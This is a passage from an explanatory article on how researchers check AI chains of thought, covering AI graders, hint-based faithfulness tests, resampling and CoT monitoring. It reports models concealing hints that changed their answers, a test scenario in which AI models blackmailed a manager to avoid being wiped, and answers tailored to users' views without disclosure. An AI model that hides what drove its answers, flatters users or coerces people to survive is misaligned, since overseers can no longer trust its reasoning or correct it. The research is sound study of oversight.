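Choosing between readings of a policy often requires someone who knows its purpose. Under Ryanair's policy, passengers "may be entitled" to a refund if their flight was at least five hours late. An and colleagues could not tell whether this included passengers who took the flight anyway. The policy also had a general rule denying refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, but a later section made exceptions, such as for passengers the airline had refused to board. The language model turned the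 general rule and its exceptions into two contradictory rules.

Ordinary rules also leave things out because readers fill them in. Under the handbook, permanent employees with two years of service can take study leave, and most people would conclude that an employee with ten months of service cannot. But the rule as written doesn't limit study leave to those employees, so if a chatbot correctly tells the employee with ten months that they can't take it, the solver will return "satisfiable".

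The instructions that An and colleagues gave their AI judges contain the same gap. In one example, a policy gives parental leave to employees with at least a year of service, and a chatbot tells someone with three months that they qualify. The instructions label this answer "invalid", but a solver given only that rule would return "satisfiable".

Experts can misread formulas too. In an example in *VeriCoT*, Charlie was born in 2005, and a premise states that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. Feng and colleagues write that a step claiming Charlie is at most 15 would contradict this premise, but both statements would be true if Charlie were ten. The solver would therefore classify the step as unsupported rather than contradictory.

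Vague terms cause similar problems. AWS recommends describing each variable in detail, including its unit and the phrases people might use for it. If the description of `serviceMonths` is only "how long the employee has worked", a model may not convert "two years" into 24.

The service can also check only what its variables cover. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the service might approve the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the solver can use only the fact that there is a note. The service is likely to list the fake note as untranslated text, which a company will miss if it looks only at the verdict.

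### Asking a model to grade each step

A simpler method is to skip the translation and ask a language model whether each step is sound. This works on any prose, including steps that no solver can handle. But the grading model can usually work out the final answer itself, and may then not check closely enough how the chain reached it.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, using solutions to mathematics problems that had the right answer but flawed reasoning. They removed a fact from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or replaced the reasoning with a circular argument. Nine leading models each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. When grading the flawed solutions, OpenAI's o1 detected that something was wrong only 25.2% of the time and GPT-5 51.6%. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 83.4%.

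In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. The flawed solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and concludes that the answer must be 20, without calculating it. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited the student with an equation that did not appear in it.

To test whether correct final answers were misleading the graders, the researchers took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models changed their verdicts in 50–87% of cases, depending on the model. This is strong evidence that they were judging the reasoning partly by its answer.

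People noticed 74.5% of the flaws in a similar test and solved 80.8% of the problems. The comparison favors people, because they saw only the easier school-level problems. Some of the flaws are also debatable. People did little better than chance at noticing deleted steps, and a teacher might reasonably forgive a student for skipping one.

A simpler kind of flaw gives a similar result. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) audited a measure of mathematical ability that counts a correct answer only if an AI judge approves the reasoning behind it. They took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each. Two judges accepted the altered solutions at the same rates as the originals, 93% and 98%. A third, which the measure's inventors had used, accepted 92% of the altered solutions and 90% of the originals.

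The judges were open-weight models, and stronger ones might do better. A single wrong number that no later step uses is also a small fault in a long solution, but the judges' only task in this measure was to find such faults. When Taşaltı and colleagues changed the final answer instead, two of the three judges rejected far more solutions. Those two rejected fewer when the same wrong number also appeared throughout the reasoning.

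A solver doesn't have this bias, because it tests each formula only against the formulas already established. But the language model that writes the formulas may have it, and could silently correct the wrong number while translating, just as an AI can repair a faulty proof while turning it into Lean code. The step that passes the solver's check would then be one that wasn't in the original chain.

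A grader gives an opinion on a step instead of carrying it out by rules that anyone can repeat, so grading is not a recomputation check. Sun and colleagues found that graders often did recompute the answer, by solving the whole problem and comparing results. This is a reasonable way to check the answer, but it doesn't test the written steps.

### Detecting mistakes from inside the model

Researchers at Meta have tried looking for errors in the model's internal activity instead of its text. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a method that draws an "attribution graph" for each step, which maps how internal features influenced one another as the model produced that step. The researchers trained a separate program to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones using properties of these graphs.

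The shape of the graph predicted errors well. The researchers also used the graphs to find individual features that contributed to a mistake, and could correct the model's reasoning by adjusting those features. This suggests that the graphs reveal some causes of errors as well as signs of them. However, the signs differed between kinds of task, so a detector trained on arithmetic might not work on tax law.

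This method doesn't recompute the step either, but guesses whether it is wrong from signs in the model's internal workings. The guesses may be good, but a model that confidently applies the wrong rule may show no such signs. The checker also needs access to those internal workings, which customers of a closed model do not have.

Its advantage is that it examines what the model did, whereas VeriCoT and Amazon's service can test only the written reasoning, which may not be faithful to the process that produced the answer.

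## Hidden hints: stated reasoning that checks out but did not produce the answer

A written argument can be sound without being the reason its author reached the conclusion. A manager who has promised a job to a friend can still write an accurate report on the friend's qualifications, and someone who checks each line will find nothing wrong. The same can happen with a chain of thought. Checking its steps can't show whether it is faithful to what produced the answer, so researchers rerun the model with something changed.

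### Slipping a hint into the question

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers to multiple-choice questions. Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models in *Lie to Me* (2026). The model first answers a question without a hint. Researchers then ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, they infer that the hint changed its answer. Another AI model then reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

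In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe how a DeepSeek model answered a history question about Pope Urban II and Jerusalem. The model correctly chose the option about pilgrimages, but switched to the option about rebuilding trade routes when the prompt added that a Stanford professor endorsed it. It did not switch when the prompt presented the trade routes option as the user's own opinion, so the professor's supposed authority seems to have caused the switch. A chain of thought that cited the professor would count as faithful, unlike one that discussed only medieval commerce.

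One switch to the hinted option is weak evidence that the hint caused it, because a model may change its answer for no obvious reason when asked twice. Suppose a model answers 300 four-option questions again without any hint, and 18 answers change. About a third of those, or six, would switch to the hinted option by chance. If 60 answers switch to that option when hints are added, the hints probably caused about 54 of the switches. Anthropic's method includes a correction of this kind.

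### How often models mention the hint

According to Young, Anthropic found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When Anthropic rewarded models for exploiting hints during training, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Those models are now long out of date, and the rates were never precise. Young's test gave 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, probably in part because its hints were more explicit. The hints changed 10,276 answers across the 12 models, and the rate of acknowledgement depended heavily on the type of hint:

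| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question list this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

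The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better.

The results also depend heavily on the judge. The figures above come from a judge that assessed whether the chain relied on the hint. Young also tried a more lenient method, which accepted any chain containing certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of AI judges. This method raised the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3% and moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first.

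Someone who reads only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint. In a rough keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning chains referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

Newer models still follow hints, although Anthropic wrote in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 used them "essentially not at all" in some settings. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on …*, a 2026 post about a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that all 30 models tested sometimes followed a wrong hint. Newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones in Anthropic's paper, though Claude Fable 5 did so more than any other Claude model in the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely mentioned the hints.

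These results are hard to compare with the older ones because OpenAI, Google and, for its recent models, Anthropic show outsiders only a summary of the chain of thought. A hint missing from the summary may have been mentioned in the full version. An automated research system carried out most of the project, and its human supervisor was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

All 30 models in the project were less likely to acknowledge a hint when it was right than when it was wrong, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arose because models sometimes get a question right on a second attempt without using the hint. After the researchers dropped the questions where this happened, the median gap was still 19 points. The lower acknowledgment of correct hints is the project's most important finding for anyone who checks steps, because a chain that defends a correct hint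 can be valid throughout, whereas one that defends a wrong answer must contain a mistake that a good check could find.

### Replacing a sentence and continuing 100 times

Hint tests show whether a chain leaves something out, but not whether the model used what the chain contains. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) point out in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* that reading the chain can't establish this. Testing it requires changing the chain and seeing whether the answer changes.

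Suppose Nadia asks a chatbot which of two flats to rent, and it recommends the second. Its chain of thought includes "The second flat is closer to her office" and "The first flat has no lift, and she has a bad knee." To test the sentence about the office, a researcher keeps everything up to and including it and has the model continue from there 100 times. The researcher then replaces that sentence with another one and collects 100 more continuations. The same procedure tests the sentence about the lift:

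| Sentence tested | Recommend the second flat, sentence kept | Recommend the second flat, sentence replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to her office | 82 of 100 | 79 of 100 |
| No lift, bad knee | 82 of 100 | 31 of 100 |

With samples of this size, chance could easily explain a difference of three but not one of 51. The lift seems to have driven the recommendation.

The office may still have mattered, because the model can bring it up again later. Suppose that in the batch where 79 of 100 samples recommend the second flat, 60 samples mention the office again, and 55 of those 60 recommend that flat. Of the 40 that never mention the office, 24 recommend it, or 60%. That is well below 82%, which suggests the office had some influence. A careful test therefore keeps resampling until the idea no longer reappears.

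### Blackmail and the stated wish to survive

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used this method on a scenario in which AI models had blackmailed someone. The model plays Alex, a company's email assistant. It reads that a manager, Kyle, will wipe it at 5 pm and that he is having an affair. Some chains of thought that ended in blackmail contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", so the obvious explanation is that the model wanted to survive.

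Macar and colleagues took 20 such chains from each of four models and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. The statements about survival disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them had almost no effect on what the model did. Removing sentences that planned the threat had a larger effect. This is evidence against taking the stated motive at face value. Something like self-preservation could still have influenced the models without appearing in the text, and the researchers claim only that they failed to find an effect.

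They also found that the choice of replacement matters. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect, often because the model ignored or soon overrode them. Replacements the model had generated at the same point worked much better, and some eliminated blackmail. A step can therefore look unimportant just because the researcher replaced it with something the model would not have written.

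Another experiment tested how a hint works when the reasoning chain never mentions it. The researchers picked 40 questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a model more likely to give a wrong answer. For each question, they took a chain that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the beginning of that chain into a prompt without the hint, had the model continue it 100 times, and repeated this with longer and longer portions of the chain.

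The more of the chain Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, appeared 30% less often in hinted chains. They call the result "nudged reasoning", as opposed to an excuse invented after the fact. A companion post, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, suggests that models may leave out a hint simply because mentioning it wouldn't help them reach an answer.

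*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that hint tests count incomplete chains as unfaithful. No short text can describe everything that happens inside a model. In some models, other measures rated faithful more than half of the chains that the hint test had marked unfaithful. This is a fair defence of the chains, but it offers a checker little reassurance, because if a hint has influenced the choice of facts, every fact can still be true and every step can still pass.

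Resampling also takes a lot of compute. A chain of 50 sentences needs 5,000 continuations at 100 per sentence, plus any repeats needed to keep an idea from reappearing. Macar and colleagues consider resampling more suitable for studying a model afterwards than for monitoring it as it works.

### Replaying an agent's failure with one action changed

The same idea can help explain why an AI agent failed at a task. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated online shop where agents answer customers, issue refunds and correct stock records. When an agent fails, another model reads the record of the run and proposes a different action for one step. The software restores the shop to its exact state before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent continue from there in five separate runs.

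An agent might succeed on a second attempt anyway, so the researchers also replay its original action at the same step, again with five continuations, and subtract that success rate. They compare this replay to a placebo in a drug trial.

In one failed run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the right refunds, but its email to the customer was incomplete. The models that diagnosed the failure disagreed about what to change:

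| Proposed change | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a better email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

The third proposal made things worse because the original refund had been correct. When that refund was left unchanged, the agent wrote a new email and got it right three times out of five.

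Two different changes rescued this run, so a successful repair does not identify a single cause. Canale and Soulis say that the step that repairs a failure need not be the step where the failure began. Five continuations are also too few to measure the effect of one change precisely. Averages over all 62 failures are more reliable. By that measure, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, but no difference between any two models was statistically significant.

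GPT-6.1 Sol was better at finding mistakes afterwards than at preventing them. Its repairs raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it could read the whole failed run, but by 30.6 points when it had to intervene during the run without knowing how it would end.

The method works only in an environment that software can reset to an earlier state. The simulated shop behaves identically every time, and the researchers confirm this before each replay. A real company can't take back an email to see what the customer would have done without it.

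### Does the real reason matter?

For a proof or a calculation, there is a good case that it doesn't, because a bad motive can't make a valid proof invalid.

People who rely on AI for advice have more reason to care, because what the model will do in other cases depends on its real reason. Suppose a chatbot recommends a pension fund and cites its low fees, but actually chose it because the customer had praised it. The fees may be low, but if the customer had praised an expensive fund, the chatbot would have recommended that one instead, and nobody could have foreseen this from the stated reason.

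*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes a test based on this idea. The tester changes whatever was described as decisive in the chain of thought and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. In the pension example, the tester would raise the fund's fees and ask again.

Unstated influences on advice appear to be common. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues …* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received information about the user's political or ethical views, either in a plain summary or in emails or browsing history from which they had to infer the views.

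All 15 models were less likely to write that they were tailoring the answer to the user's views when they had to infer those views, and also when the information came from a software tool instead of the user's message. The second gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. This is worrying because AI agents now get much of their information through tools. Some answers may have matched the user's views by chance, since each question had only two sides. The researchers reduced this problem by leaving out questions on which the model took a firm position without the information.

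A hiring experiment shows how such an influence can survive a check of every step. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in the name, which suggested a gender and ethnicity. Chains of thought virtually never mention such biases. Yet the kinds of sentence that appeared in the chain, such as a remark that the candidate was overqualified, could explain on average 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and White men. A checker could confirm each remark against the résumé without noticing that the model made it more often about some candidates than others.

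*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns that people increasingly rely on chains of thought in medicine and law, where such selection could do serious harm. The real reason for an answer can matter even in calculations, if someone plans to trust the next answer without checking it. A model that copied a correct answer from a leaked key will probably do worse when there is no key.

### Tasks too hard to do silently

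METR, an AI evaluation organisation, replies in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that most safety work does not need complete faithfulness. It suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks requiring memory or planning, rather than as an account of its reasons. If a task is too hard for a model to do without the scratchpad, the important work should appear there.

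*LLM CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires …* (Dhoot, 2026) tested this on 11 models, extending an earlier study that covered only Google's Gemini. Some hints gave the wrong answer directly, while others required a calculation. For example, a hint might number the letters from A = 0 and give the answer as the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2, and the hint points to C.

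GPT-5.5 silently followed the simple hints 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same wrong answers without a hint. When hints required a calculation, no model exceeded its baseline by more than 5 points, and models that followed such a hint usually wrote out the calculation.

This supports monitoring of difficult tasks, but it doesn't show that models can't hide such work, because they may be less inclined to follow a hint that takes effort. Which tasks are difficult also varies. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could solve hints based on multiplying long numbers without writing anything down. These hints were easier than they looked, because the remainder after dividing by 4 depends only on the last two digits of each number. Models mostly wrote out their work even when they didn't need to. Dhoot warns that this habit could disappear if developers trained models against monitors,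 and that a model could write its reasoning in a form people can't read.

### Faithful reasoning and useful monitoring

Li and colleagues argued in November 2026, using two case studies, that faithfulness and usefulness for monitoring each need their own evidence. Much of this dispute treats evidence for one as evidence for the other.

In the first, a model looked for security flaws in code. When the researchers suppressed an internal signal associated with identifying a flaw, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This is some evidence that the stated reasoning reflected the model's internal processing. But a jury of three AI models graded only 42% of the analyses correctly, even with the reference answers. Calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. In one case the jury accepted a claim that hidden characters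 could make the program overflow its memory, although the functions involved all stop at the same character. A monitor can therefore lack the ability to judge a chain of reasoning even if the chain is faithful.

The second case study used hints like the one about Pope Urban II. An AI monitor correctly judged whether the hint had changed the answer in all 22 cases, but seven attempts to find a specific place in the model where the hint took effect all failed. Most reasoning chains mentioned the professor, but that doesn't show they described the professor's influence accurately.

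Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about chains of thought should state which links they tested and which they assumed. In their example, a university wants to audit a tutoring assistant for deference to authority. On this evidence, the university could use the monitor in similar cases to flag answers that a hint had swayed, but it should not show students the chain as an account of how the assistant reached its answer. Even the monitor's use for flagging is limited, because it was given the correct answers and a simple rule that looked only at the assistant's final answer did just as well.
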